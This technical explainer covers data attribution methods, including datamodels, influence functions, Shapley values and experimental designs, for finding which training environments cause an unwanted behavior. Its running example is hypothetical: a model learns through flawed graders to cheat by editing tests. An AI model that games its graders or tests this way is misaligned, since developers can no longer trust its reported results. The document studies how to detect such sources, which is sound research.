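Kernel ridge regression fits the weights θ to the known scores, with a penalty that limits overfitting. The fitted function predicts a score for any selection, rather than giving each task one fixed score.

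This kind of kernel model could match any pattern of interactions exactly if the developer scored every possible selection. With fewer scores, it can only interpolate. Suppose the score is 0 with neither of two sources, 60 with source A alone and 60 with source B alone. A linear model predicts 120 for both together. The kernel model, with γ at its default of 1/2 and no penalty, predicts 73. That is close to the truth if the sources are redundant and the true score is 60, but the model would make the same prediction if the effects were additive and the true score were 120. If both sources are necessary, the three known scores are all 0, and the kernel model also predicts 0 for the pair, because it can't represent an interaction that no run has revealed.

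The kernel also gives every task the same weight in the distance. Removing C from a mixture of 21 environments therefore produces a mixture that is only a small distance away, whether C is essential to the behavior or irrelevant. The model can still learn that C matters, but only from enough scored selections with and without C.

### A shortcut that replaces retraining

Scoring many selections normally means training many models. Zhang and colleagues approximate those runs with the gradients of one starting model. For weights W near the starting weights W₀, the model's output on an input x is roughly:

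f_W(x) ≈ f_W₀(x) + ∇f_W₀(x) · (W − W₀)

The procedure computes the starting outputs and gradients for all the data once, then compresses the gradients with a random projection that roughly preserves the distances between them. Training on a selection then becomes a small logistic regression, with the compressed gradients as inputs and the change in the weights as the unknown. Solving it takes seconds, so the developer can repeat it for many selections on ordinary processors. The developer then applies each solution to the test data to estimate a score, and fits the kernel model to these estimates.

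The approximation's average relative error ranged from 0.43% in the reinforcement learning experiment to 2.40% in one on modular arithmetic. But an approximation with small average errors in a model's outputs can still misestimate how often a rare behavior occurs. The approximation also assumes that the weights stay close to their starting values, which fits poorly with a long reinforcement learning run that teaches a model an entirely new behavior.

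### When linear surrogates match influence functions

Zhang and colleagues also explain how the two main additive methods are related. Let F(s) be the score as a function of the weight given to each task, with all weights equal to 1 for the full mixture. Its slope at that point, ∇F, contains the tasks' influence values. A linear datamodel learns from selections that include each task with probability p. If third-order effects are small and there are enough runs, its coefficients β are approximately:

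β ≈ ∇F + (p − 1)·M·1 + ½(1 − 2p)·diag(M)

M is the matrix of second derivatives of F with respect to the task weights. M·1 is the vector of its row sums, and diag(M) is its diagonal. If M is close to zero, so there are hardly any second-order effects, the coefficients equal the influence values.

The formula for the three environments, v = 60·C·(A + B − A·B), shows what happens otherwise. At the full mixture, A's slope is zero because B makes up for any reduction in A, so A's influence value would be 0. The only nonzero second derivative involving A is −60, from its overlap with B. If each environment is in 90% of the runs, the approximation gives A a coefficient of −0.1 × −60 = 6. The exact coefficient is 5.4, and the difference comes from the third-order interaction. An interaction that an influence function does not detect can therefore affect a linear datamodel's coefficients.

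The researchers checked the near-linear case with a logistic regression on breast cancer data. Across 455 training examples, the influence values correlated at 0.97 with the leave-one-out effects, and the linear datamodel's coefficients correlated at 0.98. Close agreement between the two methods is weak evidence that either correctly predicts the effect of removing more data, since both mostly measure the same slope. A large disagreement suggests that the sources may interact, although a poor Hessian approximation or too few runs could also cause it.

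The optimizer can also affect how well a linear surrogate works. When a small network learned a quadratic function in modular arithmetic with ordinary gradient descent, the curvature of its training loss kept rising, and the linear surrogate's rank correlation with the true scores eventually fell to 0.01. The correlation stayed fairly steady with two optimizers that limit curvature. The kernel surrogate stayed accurate with all three optimizers.

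### Results on robot tasks

Meta-World is a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm learns tasks such as opening a drawer or pushing an object. Zhang and colleagues used its set of ten tasks and soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They sampled 50 subsets of seven tasks and fitted the surrogates on 40 of them. The table lists, for Meta-World and three of the other experiments, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores, with standard deviations over five runs.

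| Method | Meta-World | Modular addition | Modular quadratic | Coin-flip prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.71 ± 0.11 | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.05 ± 0.10 |
| Linear surrogate | 0.76 ± 0.04 | 0.18 ± 0.02 | 0.44 ± 0.09 | 0.43 ± 0.05 |
| Kernel surrogate | 0.80 ± 0.04 | 0.30 ± 0.12 | 0.52 ± 0.08 | 0.54 ± 0.01 |

In the coin-flip experiment, the sources are worked examples in a prompt, and no training takes place. The kernel surrogate's advantage over the linear surrogate is much larger there and in modular addition than on Meta-World. On Meta-World, the linear surrogate already does well, and the gain of 0.04 is no larger than the standard deviations.

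The researchers then trained each robot task together with the three tasks that each method rated most helpful. The average reward was 18.8 with the kernel surrogate, 16.3 with influence functions and 13.1 with the linear surrogate. The standard deviation for the kernel surrogate was 5.6, so its lead is uncertain. For this test, they reduced the kernel surrogate to one score per task, the average prediction over sampled selections that include the task. This removes any information about which tasks work well together.

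The paper is inconsistent about the ground truth for its attribution scores. It defines a task's true score as its leave-one-out effect, and its abstract claims a 25% higher correlation with those effects. A method that reproduced those effects perfectly would miss redundant tasks. The correlations in the table avoid this problem because they compare scores across sampled selections of tasks. But every Meta-World selection had exactly seven tasks, so the test did not cover the full set of ten or the sets of nine left after removing one.

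### Tensor-network datamodels

A common way to keep a nonlinear datamodel manageable is to limit its interaction degree, the largest number of sources that can appear together in one interaction. Heidari and colleagues limit the rank instead. In the simplest version, called CP, a model of rank R is a sum of R products, and each product has one factor per source:

v = the sum of R products of the form (α₁ + β₁·z₁) × (α₂ + β₂·z₂) × … × (α_d + β_d·z_d)

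Here z is 1 if a source is included and 0 otherwise, and each product has its own α and β values. A source that does not affect a product has a constant factor of 1 in it.

The example with two flawed graders and a tool-use environment fits this form:

60·C·(A or B) = 60·C − 60·C·(1 − A)·(1 − B)

The behavior has degree three and rank two. Suppose now that ten of the 21 environments in the mixture share the flaw. The behavior then has degree eleven, and its expansion contains 1,023 interactions. Its rank is still two, because the second product only gains eight more factors. A rank-two model of all 21 environments has 84 parameters. A model limited to pairwise interactions has 232 coefficients and cannot represent the behavior. A model that allows every interaction up to degree eleven has about 1.4 million coefficients.

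A low-degree assumption can fit better than a low-rank one. If ten separate pairs of environments each add their own effect to the score, the degree is only two, but the rank is ten. Low rank suits behaviors that need a few ingredients, each available from several interchangeable sources.

The second version, the tensor train, goes through the sources in a fixed order and multiplies together one small matrix for each. A few running values pass from each matrix to the next. In the example, one value could indicate whether any of the environments so far had a flawed grader. This version works best when interchangeable sources are next to each other, so a developer who knows which environments share grader code could place those environments together.

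Both versions learn from the scores of retrained models by minimizing the squared error plus a penalty. The developer chooses the rank by testing predictions on selections left out of the fit. The fitted model can predict the effect of any removal, rank interactions, and provide importance scores such as Shapley values without more training runs.

### Joint removal in the 24-group task

Heidari and colleagues tested the method on a task designed to have strong interactions. A small transformer learns to follow chains of additions modulo 31, such as 2 plus 4, plus 7, plus 3. Each of ten kinds of chain depends on two additions that the model can learn only from the selected training groups, and three interchangeable groups teach each addition. The researchers trained a new model for each selection from the 24 groups and recorded the log-probability of the correct final answer.

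They fitted each datamodel to 512 and then 1,024 random selections and tested its predictions on other selections. They also used it to predict how the score would change after removing all three groups that teach one addition. Lower values are better in every column.

| Datamodel | Prediction error, 512 selections | Prediction error, 1,024 selections | Joint-removal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.741 |
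| Pairs | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.125 |
| Up to triples | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.869 |
| Up to triples, sparse | 0.635 | 0.271 | 6.292 |
| Radial kernel | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.100 |
| CP tensor | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.939 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.395 |

Doubling the number of selections hardly helped the linear model. The tensor train's error at 1,024 selections was 89% lower. With 512 selections, both tensor models were more accurate than every other model was with 1,024.

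Developers are most likely to ask what happens when redundant sources are removed together, and the methods predicted this less well. The tensor train's predictions of joint removal were typically off by about 1.4 in log-probability, which is a factor of four in the probability of a correct answer. The sparse model of triples predicted random selections far better than the linear model did, but its joint-removal error was more than twice as large.

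The way the researchers drew the selections probably explains much of this. Each group had a 50% chance of inclusion, so a typical selection had 12 of the 24 groups, but removing three groups from the full set leaves 21. Among 1,024 random selections, the expected number with at least 21 groups is 0.14. All the models therefore had to extrapolate to selections unlike any they had learned from, and the tensor models extrapolated better because their form matched the task.

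The experiment matched the theory's assumptions unusually closely because the redundancy between groups was exact. Groups that teach the same addition contain identical examples, and the researchers included those examples only once, however many of the groups they selected. They also made the model treat any addition it had not learned as adding zero, so that leaving one out had a consistent effect. Two software environments with similar graders would overlap less exactly. The experiment is good evidence that low rank helps when interactions have this structure, but it does not show how common that structure is.

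In a smaller version with 12 groups, the researchers used the fitted models to look for useful triples, with one group for each of three required additions. The tensor train became clearly better at identifying these triples as it learned from more selections. In the main comparison, though, the radial kernel and a model of triples did as well as the tensor train at choosing the single best set of groups.

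### Smaller gains in ordinary fine-tuning

Two further tests used pretrained models and more natural data. In the first, Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter language model Qwen2-7B on different selections of facts about sport and music. The linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance in the scores of new selections, and a model of pairs explained 57%. A single CP tensor model explained 67%, and an average of several explained 73%. The improvement is worthwhile, but the results varied across data splits, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points for the single tensor model. The average also took more computation to fit.

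The second test fine-tuned RoBERTa, a smaller language model, to sort news articles from the AG News dataset by topic. The researchers judged each datamodel by the importance scores computed from it. With 128 scored selections, the tensor train had the lowest error in Shapley values, at 0.329, compared with 0.337 for the radial kernel and 0.356 for the linear model. Over the full range of budgets, the radial kernel and models limited to low-degree interactions did better than the tensor models. Heidari and colleagues had not expected a large advantage, because ordinary text classification might not have the structure that motivated their method.

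A developer should therefore fit several kinds of datamodel to the same runs and compare them on data selections that none of them were fitted to. Fitting a datamodel takes little computation compared with training the models, so the developer doesn't need to commit to one assumption about the interactions in advance.

### Using these methods on a mixture of environments

None of the three studies tested emergent misalignment, or any other behavior that a large language model acquired from a mixture of training environments. Their experiments with language models used supervised fine-tuning or examples in a prompt. The only reinforcement learning test used Meta-World, where the tasks are fixed and the score is the reward rather than a side effect that the reward did not measure.

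The methods could still be useful together. Summing the estimated weight shifts of all the examples in an environment gives one vector per environment, so the influence formula can produce all 210 pairwise terms for 21 environments from a single trained model. Pairs with large terms would be reasonable candidates for joint removal, but a small term would not rule out an interaction, because of the problems with thresholds and changing rollouts.

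The developer could then retrain without some of the suspected pairs and include those runs in the data for a kernel or tensor model. This would address the weakness in the 24-group test, where the models had been trained on almost no selections close to the full set. The developer would also measure the effects of those removals directly, which is useful even if every surrogate fits poorly.

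## Shapley values for training environments

A surrogate fitted to enough retraining results can predict the behavior score for any mixture of environments. But 21 environments form more than two million mixtures, and a developer usually wants one number for each environment's share of the behavior. The best-known way to compute these shares is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. Shapley values always sum to the total, but leave-one-out effects often don't. However, an environment's share can be very different from the effect of removing it.

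### An average over orders of arrival

Suppose a developer adds sources to the training mixture one at a time, retrains the model from scratch after each addition, and records the change in the score. The change depends on which sources are already in the mixture. A source's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that source is added, taken over all possible orders.

In the example with two flawed graders, A and B, and a tool-use environment, C, the model cheats in 60% of tests if its training includes C and at least one flawed grader. Otherwise it never cheats. The table lists how many percentage points the cheating rate changes as each source is added to training.

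| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 10 | 10 | 40 |

The usual formula groups the orders by the set S of sources that arrive before source i. With n sources in total:

φᵢ = the sum, over every S without i, of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

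The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the sources in S come before i. It gives every size of S the same total weight. For A, the average change is 0 when it is added first, 30 when one other source is present and 0 when both are, so its value is 10. The change when A is added last is its leave-one-out effect, which has a weight of one third in the average here and would have a weight of 1/21 with 21 environments.

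The Shapley values can also be computed from the coefficients c_T in the expansion of v, by dividing each coefficient equally among the sources in its group. A therefore receives 60/2 from its interaction with C and −60/3 from the three-way interaction. A's leave-one-out effect counts both coefficients in full.

Tamine, Sakhi and Heymann (2025), in *Data Valuation for LLM Fine-Tuning*, list four properties that together single out the Shapley value:

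- Efficiency: the values sum to v(N) − v(∅), the total change from training on all the sources.
- Symmetry: two sources that make the same difference to every mixture get the same value.
- Null player: a source that never changes the score gets zero.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two others, its values are the sums of theirs.

Because Shapley values are additive, a developer can compute them for each test prompt and average them. Efficiency is useful when one source hides another's effect. If A alone causes a bad behavior in 60% of tests and adding demonstrations D suppresses it completely, A's leave-one-out effect is zero. The Shapley values are 30 for A and −30 for D, which sum to the correct total of zero and still show that A teaches the behavior.

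### Banzhaf values and linear regression

The Banzhaf value is a simpler average that gives every selection of the other sources the same weight. Adding A changes the score by 0 with no other source, 0 with B, 60 with C and 0 with both, so its Banzhaf value is 15. B's is also 15, and C's is 45.

These values are the same as the coefficients of the linear model that the developer fitted to all eight selections. They match because, when every selection is equally likely, a source's least-squares coefficient is the average score with it minus the average score without it, which is its Banzhaf value. A linear datamodel fitted to uniformly drawn subsets therefore estimates Banzhaf values, even if the sources interact.

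Banzhaf values do not satisfy efficiency. Here they sum to 75, although the behavior's rate is 60%. However, Tamine, Sakhi and Heymann cite earlier work in which Banzhaf values were more robust than Shapley values to noisy scores. The two can differ considerably when there are many environments, because most selections from 21 environments contain about half of them. With 21 environments, the leave-one-out effect has a weight of less than a millionth in a Banzhaf value.

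### The same credit with different effects of removal

Suppose a model trained on two sources shows a behavior in 60% of tests, and a model trained on neither never shows it. The table compares three ways this could happen.

| | Shapley values | Effect of removing one source | Pairwise interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources necessary | 30, 30 | 60 | +60 |
| Either source sufficient | 30, 30 | 0 | −60 |
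| Effects simply add | 30, 30 | 30 | 0 |

A better estimator could not separate these three cases, because the properties that define the Shapley value give the same values in all of them. The two sources are interchangeable in each case, so symmetry makes their values equal. Efficiency makes the values sum to 60, so each source gets 30. The Banzhaf values are also 30 and 30 in all three cases.

The last column, which contains the pair's coefficient c_AB, does separate them. With more sources, the Shapley interaction index averages the interaction between two sources over the possible combinations of the other sources. In the example with A, B and C, the interaction between A and B is 0 without C and −60 with it, so their index is −30. Each of them has an index of +30 with C. These signs fit the example well, since A and B are substitutes and each works only together with C.

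Even this index does not predict the effect of removing environments, because it averages over backgrounds that the developer may never use. Removing A and B from the full mixture lowers the score by 60 points, but the average of −30 would predict a fall of only 30.

Shapley values are a reasonable way to divide credit or payment among sources, and they can help a developer decide which environments to examine. In the example, A and B have positive values even though their leave-one-out effects are zero. But a source can have a high value without being at fault. C's value is four times that of either flawed grader, although nothing is wrong with C.

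Each flawed environment's value also shrinks as more environments share the flaw. With ten such environments, C's value is 54.5 and each flawed environment's is about 0.5, so a developer who examined only the highest-ranked environments would find nothing wrong with them. A supplier could exploit this by splitting a flawed environment into ten interchangeable parts. Paired with C, the single environment has a value of 30, but the ten parts would have a combined value of only 5.5. Tamine, Sakhi and Heymann cite a related criticism, that such values can be arbitrary and easy to game when the score is not precisely defined.

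To decide what to remove, the developer still needs the score of the mixture that would remain, from a surrogate or from retraining.

### Estimates from sampled mixtures

Exact Shapley values require the score of every mixture, so developers with many sources have to estimate them. The most direct method is to sample random orders, add the sources one at a time in each order, and average the change in score from adding each source. With 21 environments, each order needs up to 20 new training runs, since all orders share the empty and the full mixture.

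*Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong et al., 2025) describes a common shortcut called truncation. Additional data usually matters less as the training set grows, so the procedure stops once the changes become negligible and counts the remaining sources in that order as zero. This is risky when sources are complementary. In the example, whichever source arrives first changes nothing, so stopping after the first negligible change would give all three a value of zero. Stopping only when the score is close to that of the full mixture is safer. But if a source like D suppresses the behavior, the empty and full mixtures both score zero, and the procedure would stop before adding anything.

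Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, sample 64 orders and store each mixture's score to avoid training on any mixture twice. If a developer did this for the three-source example, A's estimate would have a standard error of about 3 points around its true value of 10. With ten flawed environments, each would have a 56% chance of receiving no credit in any of the 64 orders. Xu and colleagues reduce computation by training a logistic regression instead of a language model. They acknowledge that the ranking of sources may differ for the larger model.

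Another method fits a regression to scores from sampled mixtures. As Sun and colleagues explain, Shapley values are the solution to a weighted least-squares problem in which the fitted values must sum to the true total. A mixture of k sources out of n gets a weight proportional to:

(n − 1) / [ (number of mixtures of size k) · k · (n − k) ]

With three sources, the six mixtures between empty and full all have the same weight. Fitting them under the constraint that the fit must match the empty and full mixtures exactly gives 10, 10 and 40, while the ordinary regression gives 15, 15 and 45. The difference comes entirely from the constraint.

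With 21 environments, the weights are largest for very small and very large mixtures. If a developer samples mixtures in proportion to their weights, about 15% will lack exactly one environment and about 28% will lack one, two or three. Under uniform sampling, one mixture in 100,000 lacks exactly one. The runs needed for Shapley values therefore include many of the nearly full mixtures that were missing when Heidari and colleagues tested their surrogates on joint removals. A developer could fit a kernel or tensor surrogate to the same runs and use it to predict the effects of removing environments.

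Sun and colleagues use this regression to train a second network that predicts the values of all the training data for any new test image. One of their variants reduces computation by considering the members of one group of training data separately at a time and treating every other group as a single source. If three suppliers each provided seven environments, the developer would consider one supplier's seven environments separately and treat each of the other two suppliers as a single source. That leaves nine sources and 512 mixtures per supplier instead of two million, although the results only approximate the original Shapley values. Another variant stops each training run after a few passes through the data. This seems unsuitable for a behavior that appears late in training, as misalignment from insecure code did in Schreiber and Goldstein's tests.

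### In-Run Data Shapley

Shapley values based on retraining describe a training procedure, averaged over its randomness. A developer who finds an odd habit in a finished model may care more about what happened when that model was trained. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) proposes In-Run Data Shapley, which computes values during a single training run.

At each step t, training updates the weights w_t using a batch of examples. Let g_z be the gradient of the loss on example z, η the learning rate and ℓ the loss on a test example. For any part S of the batch, the score is the change in the test loss if only S had contributed to that step:

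U_t(S) = ℓ(w_t − η · Σ g_z) − ℓ(w_t), with the sum over the examples z in S

A training example's total value is the sum of its Shapley values over all steps. If the test example shows a bad behavior, a negative value means the training example made that behavior more likely.

A full computation would still have to consider every part of every batch, so Wang, Mittal and colleagues approximate the change in the loss. Because one step moves the weights very little, a first-order approximation is often adequate:

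U_t(S) ≈ −η · Σ ∇ℓ · g_z

Each example now adds the same amount whatever else is in S, so averaging over orders has no effect and the Shapley value of z is −η ∇ℓ · g_z. This is the ideal form of TracIn, which Guu and colleagues criticized for hiding the value of redundant examples. Despite its name, the first-order version is therefore additive attribution by gradient similarity.

The second-order version adds the curvature of the test loss, using its matrix of second derivatives H. Multiplying out the square gives a term for each example alone and one for each pair, much like the pairwise correction to influence functions. The Shapley value gives half of each pair's term to each of its members:

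value of z = −η ∇ℓ · g_z + ½ η² g_zᵀ H · (the sum of the gradients in the batch)

Suppose the test loss is 100x², where x is one weight's distance from its best value. The weight starts at x = 0.4, where the loss is 16, and two examples in the same batch each move it 0.1 closer. Together they lower the loss by 12. The first-order version gives each example −8, which overstates the total by a third. The second-order version gives each −6, which is exact because the loss is quadratic.

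These pairwise terms cover only examples in the same step. Every step starts from the weights that training on all the data produced, so the method does not account for how removing an early example would change later steps. If two examples each halve the loss in separate steps, the earlier one gets twice as much credit, although removing either one and retraining would raise the final loss by the same amount.

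In reinforcement learning, the in-run method would also hold the recorded rollouts fixed, as an influence function does. In the three-source example, the rewarded test edits occur in rollouts from A and B, so those environments would probably receive most of the credit, whereas retraining gives C the largest share. The in-run result would be more useful for finding the faulty graders, but it would not show that removing C stops the cheating.

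On GPT-2, the first-order approximation of how much a training step changes the loss was generally within 10% of the true change, and the second-order approximation was within 4%. These figures apply to single steps and don't measure how well the values predict the effect of retraining on less data. The values can still help with cleaning data. About 16% of the examples from the Pile, an already filtered collection of pretraining text, had negative values for the model's performance, and training without them converged faster. Computing the first-order version takes almost no extra time if there is enough memory. But the developer has to choose the test examples before training starts or save enough intermediate weights to repeat the calculation, and developers often discover unwanted habits only after training.

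The formulas above assume plain gradient descent, but most developers use Adam or similar optimizers, which rescale each update using running averages of past gradients. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated retraining-based values for the same data and architecture under plain gradient descent and under Adam, and found a correlation of only 0.06 between the two sets. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because retraining-based values are highly unstable. The paper gives two correlations between the original in-run scores and true contributions under Adam, 0.11 in one place and 0.74 in another.

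Ding and colleagues derived a version for Adam. Its values had a correlation above 0.99 with measured contributions, and training ran at about 95% of normal speed. However, they define a contribution with Adam's running averages held fixed, whichever examples are left out, so the high correlation does not show that the values would predict the results of retraining.

### Shapley values of preference datasets

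The closest work to valuing the sources of a post-training mixture is that of Tamine, Sakhi and Heymann. They train one model on each preference dataset and estimate how every combination of datasets would behave from those models alone. Let π₀ be the starting model and πᵢ the model trained on dataset i. For a response y to a prompt x, the estimated score after training on the datasets in S is:

log π₀(y|x) + Σ [ log πᵢ(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) ], with the sum over the datasets i in S

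This approach, called language model arithmetic, has been proven to rank responses exactly as a model trained on the datasets one after another would, provided every stage of training reaches its exact optimum. Each dataset then multiplies the relative odds of two responses by a fixed factor, regardless of the order in which the datasets are used. Real training does not reach the exact optimum at every stage.

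The first version of the study, from December 2025, estimated Shapley values for four sources of the UltraFeedback preference data using SmolLM, a model with 135 million parameters. It needed four training runs instead of one for each combination of sources. One source, Evol-Instruct, had a positive value for helpfulness but the most negative value of the four for harmlessness.

A revised version uses nine datasets and four models, the largest being Phi-3.5-mini. Each model needs nine training runs instead of 511. To score a combination of datasets, the researchers take 16 responses that the starting model wrote to each prompt, pick the one with the highest estimated score, and have separate reward models grade it. They do this for all 512 combinations, so the Shapley values are exact for the estimated scores.

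To check the estimates, the researchers trained models on three combinations, with three, six and nine sources, in three different orders, and compared how strongly each model preferred the better of two responses. The average error was never more than twice the difference between repeated runs of the same training. They also used SmolLM to compare training on one dataset after another with the usual practice of mixing the datasets. The resulting models preferred different responses in 1.3% to 3.0% of the pairs.

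These results are encouraging for ordinary preference data. But the researchers did not compute Shapley values from models trained on every combination, so nobody knows how accurate the estimates are. Three combinations also can't show whether the method would detect an unusual interaction among the nine sources.

The formula makes that unlikely, because it assumes that effects add in log-probability. If two datasets cause a behavior only together, a model trained on either one behaves like the starting model, so the formula predicts no change from combining them. If either dataset alone makes a bad response 100 times more likely relative to a good one, and training on both still makes it only 100 times more likely, the formula predicts a factor of 10,000. The rule for picking responses can create interactions in the final grades, but it can't recover the ones the formula misses. The rule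 also limits the test to responses that the starting model already gives, which would exclude a behavior that appears only after training.

### Values when there are many sources

*An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) examines how one dataset's Shapley value changes as the number of other datasets grows. It assumes that the score depends smoothly on the average features of the pooled data and that the other datasets are independent samples from a common population.

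Adding one dataset to k others then moves the average by roughly 1/k, multiplied by the dataset's size relative to the typical size. The Shapley value averages this over all values of k. With n datasets, it is approximately:

relative size × c × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1)) / n

Here c measures how far the dataset differs from the population in a direction that affects the score. For a dataset of typical size, the value is about 0.17c with 21 sources and 0.05c with 100. The value shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, and the approximation error shrinks as 1/n. The relative error therefore falls only as 1/log n, so going from 21 sources to 3,500 would reduce it by a factor of less than three.

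An estimator's error has to shrink faster than the values, or it will eventually obscure them. Tamine, Vono and colleagues prove that when the estimator samples random orders, its relative error goes to zero if the number of orders grows faster than n²/(log n)². This requirement is cautious, and the error fell faster than expected in their simulations.

The simulations used 50 to 3,500 artificial sources, each with up to 50 data points, and a simple formula instead of a trained model. The researchers repeated them 30 times with three estimators, and all three moved closer to the approximation as the number of sources grew. They could not compare the estimators with exact Shapley values, which are impossible to compute for so many sources.

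The analysis assumes that the composition of the data matters, not the amount. This is similar to the averaging rule that came closer to describing Paulo and colleagues' results with bad career advice. The analysis is less suitable for a mixture of 21 environments in which only one teaches a necessary skill. A random half of that mixture will include that environment about half the time, so even large selections can behave quite differently from the whole.

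## How many training runs it takes to find an interaction

Datamodels, Shapley estimates and joint removals all involve retraining models and scoring them, and a developer can retrain only a limited number. The table lists how many mixtures some common plans require for 20 environments.

| Plan | Mixtures to train |
|---|---|
| Full mixture and every single removal | 21 |
| The same, plus every pair removed | 211 |
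| 64 random orders for Shapley values | 1,280 before reuse |
| Every possible mixture | 1,048,576 |

The random orders share many of the smallest and largest mixtures, so storing and reusing each mixture's score reduces the 1,280 evaluations to about 1,100 training runs. All these counts assume that one run per mixture is enough.

### What noise adds

Suppose that repeated runs on the same mixture vary with a standard deviation σ, and that the developer trains r models on each mixture. A simple difference, such as a leave-one-out effect, compares two mixtures. An interaction compares four: both sources, each one alone, and neither. Its variance is therefore twice as large:

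standard error of a difference = σ · √(2/r)

standard error of an interaction = σ · √(4/r)

If the standard deviation between runs (σ) is 5 percentage points, a 10-point difference between two mixtures equals two standard errors with two runs per mixture, or 4 runs in total. A 10-point interaction involves four mixtures and needs four runs of each to reach the same threshold, or 16 runs in total.

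These are low estimates. If the true effect is exactly two standard errors, about half of all experiments will measure a smaller effect and miss the two-standard-error threshold. An 80% chance of passing it takes about 8 runs for the difference and 32 for the interaction. The calculation also assumes that the developer already knows σ. With only four runs, the estimate of σ is so poor that the usual threshold rises from 2 standard errors to 4.3.

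A σ of 5 may also be optimistic. Nautiyal's three runs with identical settings had a standard deviation of 30 points. With that much spread, detecting a 10-point difference takes 144 runs, and detecting a 10-point interaction takes 576. More test prompts would reduce the spread from testing but not the spread from training.

Testing many pairs also creates false alarms. If none of the 190 pairs interact, about nine estimates will still be more than two standard errors from zero by chance. Every estimate also uses the full mixture's score, so a single unlucky run of the full mixture shifts all 190 in the same direction, which makes it the best run to repeat.

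### Factorial designs and aliasing

In a full factorial design, the developer trains on every combination of a few chosen sources. Suppose the developer suspects four environments and keeps the other 16 in every run. The four suspects can be included or left out in 16 combinations, so the design takes 16 runs. For any pair of suspects, four runs include both, four include only the first, four include only the second, and four include neither. The 16 runs therefore measure each of the six pairwise interactions as precisely as 16 runs devoted to that pair would, while separate experiments for all six pairs would take 96 runs.

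However, each estimate averages over runs with and without the other suspects. In the example with two flawed graders, A and B, and a tool-use environment, C, a factorial experiment gives the same interaction of −30 between A and B as the Shapley interaction index, so the developer also needs to look at the three-way interaction or the individual scores.

A fractional factorial design saves runs by training on only a chosen subset of the combinations. Leaving out the rest makes some effects impossible to tell apart, which statisticians call aliasing. The eight mixtures of A, B and C can be split into two balanced halves. The table gives each source's apparent effect, which is the average score with it minus the average score without it.

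| Mixtures used | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, B alone, C alone, all three | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| None, A and B, A and C, B and C | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| All eight | 15 | 15 | 45 |

All three environments look equally responsible in the first half of the runs, but only C does in the second. In the first half, the runs with A are exactly those in which B and C are both present or both absent, so A's effect is mixed with the interaction between B and C. A's true average effect is 15 points, but the estimate is 30 in the first half, where the interaction adds 15 points, and 0 in the second, where it subtracts 15. No analysis of four runs alone could separate A's effect from the interaction.

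For 20 environments, a standard design with 24 runs can estimate each environment's individual effect if there are no interactions. With 40 runs, pairwise interactions no longer distort these estimates, but the interactions still can't be separated from one another. Separating all 190 pairwise interactions takes 512 runs in the standard designs and still requires assuming that no three environments interact, which is false when many graders share a flaw. These designs, like uniformly random selections, include few mixtures containing nearly all the environments, so a small factorial design around the full mixture is better for studying the removal of one or two environments.

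*Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (Mao and Du, 2026) applies experimental design to pretraining data, where the developer varies each domain's share of a fixed budget. Mao and Du reanalyzed 512 small training runs on mixtures of 17 domains. Adding a term for each of the 136 pairs of domains improved the fit significantly, and the four strongest interactions all involved general web text. For example, scientific papers looked unhelpful alone but lowered the loss when combined with general web text.

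They then designed new sets of mixtures, in which most shares were zero, a half or one. In simulations, these designs ranked mixtures as well as the original 512 runs did, with about a quarter fewer runs. The simulations assumed the fitted pairwise model was correct, so they cannot show how well the designs would work if there were a threshold or a three-way interaction.

Whether interactions show up can also depend on which mixtures are tested. *TiKMiX* (2025) tested 254 mixtures made by scaling each domain's usual share by a factor between 0.5 and 2, and found that an additive model predicted the results well. The narrow range may explain the good fit, since most smooth functions are nearly linear over a small enough range. A developer tracing a behavior removes a domain completely, and none of these mixtures did that.

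### Grouping, branching and screening

Grouping environments reduces all of these counts. With five groups of four, the full mixture and single-group removals take 6 runs, removing pairs of groups takes 10 more, and testing every combination takes 32 in total. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to training examples. Leave-one-out retraining takes k + 1 models for k groups, instead of n + 1 for n individual examples. The paper's experiments mostly grouped gradient-based scores, which made them up to 10–50 times faster to compute. The models were no larger than BERT, an early language model.

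The choice of groups mattered. When the researchers grouped examples randomly in sets of 64, the most important groups were about half helpful and half harmful by their individual scores. When they grouped examples with similar gradients, the most important group contained only helpful ones. After they removed the lowest-ranked half of a text dataset and retrained, accuracy was 84.2% with groups of 1,024 and 64.8% with individual scores. But grouping can also lose information. With groups of 256, one method's score for finding mislabeled examples in that dataset fell from 0.667 to 0.508, where 0.5 is chance.

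Grouping additive scores doesn't reveal redundancy inside a group, but retraining without the whole group does. If a developer groups environments by shared grader code, A and B fall into the same group, and one retraining run without that group reveals their redundancy. Grouping A with demonstrations that suppress test editing could hide the effects of both, because they might cancel.

Another way to reduce compute is to train one model partway, save a checkpoint, and start many short runs from it. If the short runs cover the last fifth of training, all 211 mixtures take about as much compute as 43 full runs. This assumes that the relevant learning happens after the checkpoint. If C has already taught the model to find and change files, the model may still cheat after C is dropped. That result would show that the model no longer needs C, but it wouldn't rule out that the model needed C earlier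 in training.

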